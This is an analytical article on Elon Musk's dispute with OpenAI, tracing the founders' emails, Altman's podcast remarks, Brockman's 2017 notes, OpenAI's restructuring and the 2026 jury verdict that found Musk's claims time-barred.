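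In its March 2024 reply, OpenAI ended the quotation there with an ellipsis. In the full text, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces from the trial exhibits, Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". The omitted words help Musk because they describe openness as the plan for years to come. They also make it sound more like a way to attract researchers than a principle.

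Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence of what he thought about a whole paragraph, but he approved the same idea twice more. In March 2016 Brockman showed him an answer for a Wired fact-checker, saying that OpenAI would give away its research for now but might hold back dangerous technology later. Musk wrote, "Sounds good." In April 2018 he answered "Sounds fine" to a draft charter in which OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce publication. Musk therefore knew that OpenAI might one day keep its work private, and he left this out when he said the name was "supposed to mean open source". But the reason for secrecy in all three cases was danger. None of the passages mentions protecting OpenAI from competitors, which Sutskever gave in 2023 as the bigger reason for its secrecy about GPT-4.

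### Episode 419

Altman returned to Fridman's show in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk sued. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said he did not know what the lawsuit was "really about". He said OpenAI had started as a research laboratory with no idea that it would ever sell a product. When it needed far more capital, it patched its structure, then patched it again, and the result looked "eyebrow-raising, to say the least". He said each decision was reasonable at the time, but he would do it totally differently if he could start again.

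This is believable about products, since language models were not yet important in 2015. But it makes the move towards profit sound more accidental than it was, because the founders were planning a for-profit company less than two years after the launch. Altman also said he would "heavily discourage" any start-up from beginning as a nonprofit and adding a for-profit arm later. He admitted that the founders would have started as a company too if they had known what was going to happen. Musk could fairly reply that OpenAI had used the nonprofit status Altman now regretted to raise his donations and recruit idealistic researchers.

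When Fridman suggested that OpenAI's people had chosen to part ways with Musk, Altman replied that "Elon chose to part ways." He said Musk had thought OpenAI would fail and "wanted total control to turn it around". By Altman's account, Musk had wanted at different times a for-profit he could control or a merger with Tesla, and he left when the others refused. The emails support most of this, although Altman didn't mention Musk's stated plan to give up some of that control.

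Fridman then asked what "open" meant. Altman said that with hindsight he would "pick a different name". He said the important kind of openness was giving people powerful tools for free, as a public good, and said, "We don't run ads on our free version." He thought OpenAI should open-source some things and not others, and that the argument had become a religious battle with no room for nuance.

Altman did not believe that open source was Musk's real concern. Musk had offered to drop the suit if OpenAI renamed itself ClosedAI, which Altman took as a sign that he was not serious about it. Altman also said that xAI had published nothing until people called Musk a hypocrite, and then promised to release Grok that week. The timing was awkward for Musk, but Altman was a little unfair, because Musk had suggested in episode 400 that models be published after about six months, and Grok was four months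 old.

Fridman also had doubts about the suit. He did not think it was "legally serious" and saw it more as a way of making a point about the company leading the race to AGI. He was not offering a legal analysis, and Musk's claims eventually reached a jury. Fridman told Altman that he hated lawsuits and that Musk should just try to win by making Grok better than GPT. Altman called the suit "unbecoming of a builder" but hoped that he and Musk would one day be on good terms.

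### Free, with advertising

In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models, which fit the policy Altman had described to Fridman of publishing some things and not others. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, so when he described the policy, OpenAI had not released one for more than four years. Before that release, Altman had hinted at new open-source models in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which also covered whether OpenAI should sell advertising and whether it had ever needed to become less open.

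Altman's point about advertising has held up less well. He had offered Fridman the absence of ads in the free version of ChatGPT as evidence that OpenAI was providing a public good and not making money from its free users. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing ads there. Altman had not promised that it never would, and the income may help keep the service free. But if the free version carries ads, "open" means little more than free to use. Google's search engine, which is also free and carries ads, would be open in the same sense, though Musk says he chose the name OpenAI to mean the opposite of Google.

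### Brockman's journal

The dispute became more personal when Musk's lawyers obtained Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017 and quoted them in a court filing. OpenAI answered with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which printed longer passages around the quotations.

| Brockman's notes, autumn 2017 | Musk's reading, as OpenAI quotes his filing | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, on a call, wants an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" | He insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic | He was describing a move to a "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
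| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | His co-founders had secret plans | Musk and his staff knew their preference, and they would have accepted a well-funded nonprofit |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | Brockman was worrying about how to conceal the plans | Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break |
| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Brockman knew that the plan was wrong | It would be wrong to accept Musk's terms and then convert without him |

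OpenAI is right about the first entry. Musk's lawyers quoted his words about philanthropy but left out the for-profit forms he mentioned in the same sentence. However, he said on the call that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form" and that keeping the moral high ground was "absolutely vital", so he was not proposing an ordinary business.

Brockman's November entries are harder for OpenAI to explain. OpenAI says that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. By OpenAI's account, they never accepted, so they never lied. This account fits Brockman's worry that a commitment would turn out to be "a lie" if they created a b-corp three months later. But he also wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit,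 "just without him". If Musk already knew what they wanted, it is unclear why Brockman expected that accusation to be correct. He may have been imagining what would happen if they accepted Musk's terms and later broke them, but this is not clear from the entry.

In the same notes, Brockman wrote of Musk, "The true answer is that we want him out." CTech's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial* quotes another entry from that autumn about "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". OpenAI admits that its leaders considered removing Musk from the board but says they decided it would be wrong. By the time they created the capped-profit company in 2019, Musk had resigned and seen the draft announcement. This differed considerably from the secret conversion that Brockman had called "morally bankrupt". TechCentral.ie reports that Brockman tried to give that entry a more favourable interpretation when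 he testified.

OpenAI's post does not discuss the entry that Musk's lawyer emphasized most at trial: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported his testimony that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion. Wanting to be rich does not prove that Brockman deceived anyone, but it weakens OpenAI's claim that its founders moved towards a for-profit because of the cost of computing. Musk had some warning of this motive, because Sutskever and Brockman told him in their email of 20 September 2017 that they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions.

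## From the interview to the lawsuits and the 2026 verdict

Musk took his complaint to court on 29 February 2024, less than four months after episode 400, when he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court. He dropped that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' demurrer, a request to dismiss a case on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a legal claim. He sued again in federal court on 5 August, and that case went to trial in 2026.

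Three days before the second filing, Fridman released his fifth interview with Musk, episode 438. It runs for more than eight hours and is mostly about Neuralink, and Musk speaks for roughly the first hour and a half. The podcast's outline of the episode lists a chapter of about two minutes on xAI and none on OpenAI. The extracts in Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)* include his view that "whatever AI wins" should seek the truth and not be forced to lie, but nothing about OpenAI. Musk may have mentioned the company in passing, but he clearly did not use the interview to preview his lawsuit.

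### The federal case before the trial

Musk and xAI brought 26 claims against OpenAI, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them early on, including racketeering and breach of an express contract. In April 2025 she divided the case into two phases, the first on the charity and Musk's donations and the second on competition law. In a motion asking her to rule without a trial, OpenAI (2025) said Musk had promised to prove the breach of a "founding agreement". That October, when the judge made him choose between two overlapping claims, he kept one for unjust enrichment and gave up his last contract claim, so the supposed agreement was no longer part of the case when it reached a jury.

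Musk had also tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending. According to a later filing by OpenAI (2026), he argued that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not approved the plan and might never do so. The judge denied his request in March 2025, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. She held that he had not met the high standard for halting a company's plans before trial, but offered him an early trial on his main claims. In the same ruling, she let the charitable trust claim go ahead.

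OpenAI then countersued Musk, accusing him of harassment and of making a fake offer to buy the company. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported in August that these counterclaims could proceed. The judge left them for the second phase, so the jury in Oakland did not consider them.

Meanwhile OpenAI changed its restructuring plans. One aim of the ideas Altman had shared with Microsoft in February 2022 was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed what it later called a "substantially different form of recapitalization", and the version it completed on 28 October left the nonprofit in charge. Microsoft owns 27 percent of the new public benefit corporation, and other investors and employees own 47 percent, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. That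 leaves about 26 percent for the nonprofit. The article describes the result as a profit-seeking company "with a charitable shareholder", controlled in form by the nonprofit.

After the restructuring, Musk could no longer say that the nonprofit was about to lose formal control. But it also removed the caps on investors' returns, which brought OpenAI much closer to the "maximum-profit" company he had described in 2023.

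### What the jury was asked

Three claims reached the jury. Each resembles something Musk had said in public, though he had not said all of it to Fridman.

| Musk's public complaint | Legal claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was created as an open-source nonprofit (episode 400) | Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
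| It now seeks "maximum profit" (episode 400) | Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI's for-profit company | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Microsoft controls it (Twitter, 2020 and 2023) | Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | Not reached | Not reached |

The charitable trust claim was the most important. To create such a trust, a donor must intend to do so and hand over property for a charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had given to a charity's general funds, like any other donor, and that such a gift creates no trust the donor can enforce. It also argued that he had not given the money to OpenAI. He had paid some of it to an arm of Y Combinator, which was collecting donations for OpenAI until OpenAI got its own tax exemption, and the rest into donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend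 where the money goes, but the fund owns it.

The judge rejected both arguments on 15 January 2026, in a ruling FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The funds had given to OpenAI on Musk's recommendation. She thought that barring him from suing because he had used an intermediary would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She left for trial the question of whether he had given the money for a specific purpose. Musk had testified that he gave it on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit.

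Musk's "closed source" complaint was therefore part of the trust claim, and he had some evidence for it. In 2019 Microsoft received an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing its promise to seek to open-source its technology with a promise to "seek to distribute it". But the jury had no separate question about open source. If the jurors had reached the merits, they would have decided whether OpenAI had breached a trust, and their answer would not have shown how much the closed models mattered.

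Musk's fears about AI were even less relevant to the claims. He described them in his testimony, as he had on Fridman's podcast, but the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI was careless about safety or whether Google had been a danger in 2015. Fraud was also not among the claims on the verdict form, although the judge had found enough evidence for a trial on whether Altman and Brockman falsely assured Musk in 2017 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

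Neither OpenAI's motion, parts of which are redacted, nor the judge's January order mentions the podcast. The interview and the lawsuit seem to be linked by their shared content, which is sometimes very similar. Musk told Fridman that OpenAI had become "closed source for maximum profit". Under oath before the trial, he said he had begun to suspect in 2017 that his co-founders' "real goal was to create a closed-source maximum-profit entity". By dating the suspicion to 2017, he gave OpenAI an argument that he had sued too late.

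### What Musk knew before August 2021

According to FindLaw's article on the verdict, the statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024. Counting back from that date gives cut-offs of 5 August 2021 for the first claim and 5 August 2022 for the second. Before the verdict, MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported the first cut-off as August 2021.

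Under California law, if a claimant could not reasonably have known about a harm when it occurred, the time limit for suing starts when he discovers it or has reason to. In a California case that OpenAI cited, the court held that the time limit for a fraud claim starts once someone learns "facts that should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation". So the jury had to consider what Musk knew, or had good reason to suspect, before August 2021.

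Episode 400 could not settle that question, because it proves only that Musk was unhappy by November 2023, which nobody disputed. If it had been his first complaint, it might even have helped him, since that date falls well inside both deadlines. But what he had seen and said earlier hurt his case.

OpenAI had plenty of evidence. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and the draft announcement in March 2019. Microsoft's $1 billion investment became public that July. In February 2020, Musk complained on Twitter about OpenAI's drift towards profit. On 24 September, ten days after his last payment towards OpenAI's rent, he complained there about Microsoft's hold over it.

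Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far it was going. He had some good evidence. Altman's message of March 2019 described the capped-profit company as one whose investors "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the cap. An OpenAI witness put it at "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit would share in what was left. The judge also found no evidence that Altman told Musk that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. A donor could read the 2019 announcement and picture a small commercial arm attached to a research charity, when the staff and the technology were moving to the company.

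When OpenAI's lawyer asked about the term sheet at trial, Musk replied that "if you've got a capped profit situation, it hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal", according to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026). Musk also testified that after his September 2020 post, Altman texted him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission as a nonprofit. If the capped company was acceptable and Altman was still reassuring him, the breach came later.

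In January 2026, Musk's side dated his discovery to 2023, when OpenAI announced its $10 billion deal with Microsoft. By the time of the trial, he was pointing to 2022, when he learned that OpenAI was worth $20 billion. He sent Altman his "bait and switch" text about that valuation in October 2022, only about two months inside the two-year limit. Either date would have put his claims within the limit, but the change did not make his account more convincing.

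Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken its promises also made it harder to show that he had sued in time. He wanted the jurors to see the 2019 company and the Microsoft deals as a betrayal, but he needed them to believe that the same events had not looked like one to him at the time. He could reconcile the two by arguing that the real breach was the scale of what followed. This was probably his best argument, but it was difficult to make after he had publicly called OpenAI captured in 2020.

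OpenAI was still not certain to win on the deadline. In January the judge found "competing narratives" about when Musk should have known, and sent the question to trial. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to him, but the jurors did not have to. The test also worked against him because it depends on what a reasonable person would have looked into. Musk was a founder and one of the largest donors, and he could have asked Altman for the terms of the cap. His employee Shivon Zilis, later a fellow plaintiff, was on OpenAI's board.

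### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk spent parts of three days on the stand and told the jurors the case was very simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jurors also heard from Altman, Brockman, Nadella and two former directors who had voted to fire Altman in 2023. OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

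On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that they found the trust claim barred at question 1 of the form and the unjust enrichment claim barred at question 3. The instructions then required them to skip the remaining questions, including whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had done anything wrong. The claim against Microsoft also failed because, as Local News Matters explained, Microsoft could not be liable for helping with a breach once the claim for the breach itself was gone.

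The jurors also did not reach OpenAI's other defences. One was laches, the argument that an unreasonable delay in suing had harmed the defendants. Another was "unclean hands", the rule that a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter cannot ask a court for fairness. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that this defence concerned Musk's efforts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival AI business.

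The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as adding that this was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

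The $150 billion in that headline is nearly 4,000 times the $38 million that Musk donated. The sum could be so large because unjust enrichment is measured by what the defendants gained rather than what the claimant lost, and OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the verdict. Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to himself. He also asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. AP's report of the same remedies gives no total. The judge dismissed the claims without having to set a figure.

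### "A calendar technicality"

Within hours, Musk said on X that the judge and jury had decided the case on a "calendar technicality" rather than its merits, and promised to appeal. bbctodays.pages.dev's *Musk loses OpenAI court battle*, apparently a copy of a BBC report, also quotes him as saying the ruling gave people "a free license to loot charities" as long as they could hide it for a few years. He called the judge a "terrible activist" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf".

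He was right that the jury did not decide the merits, a point Daily Journal made in its headline, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). His claim about quiet looting is much weaker. The discovery rule protects people from wrongdoing they could not have known about, and Musk was allowed to rely on it. He lost because the jurors thought he knew or should have known in time to sue. The ruling does not bind the state attorneys general, who usually enforce charitable trusts. Musk had asked to sue on California's behalf but was turned down.

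Deadlines for lawsuits also exist for ordinary reasons. Memories fade, and much of this trial was about what a few people had meant in emails and conversations from 2017. Other people also make decisions assuming that an arrangement is settled. Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and employees accepted shares as part of their pay. If Musk had sued in 2020, when he first said that OpenAI was captured, a court could have stopped the change while it was much smaller, but by 2026 he was asking a court to take apart one of the most valuable companies in the world.

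An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Winning on the facts would be difficult because appeals courts overturn a trial judge's factual findings only when they are clearly wrong, and when someone should have become suspicious is largely a question of fact. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, who said that verdicts from advisory juries, which are rare, technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Musk would therefore have to attack the judge's findings, although the jury's unanimity makes it harder to present the result as one judge's bias. He would have more room to argue that the judge misapplied the law on when the time limit for suing starts.

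IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reported that he planned to warn of a bad precedent for charities and long-term donors, but that his lawyers had not yet set out their legal arguments. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether he has filed the appeal or where it stands.
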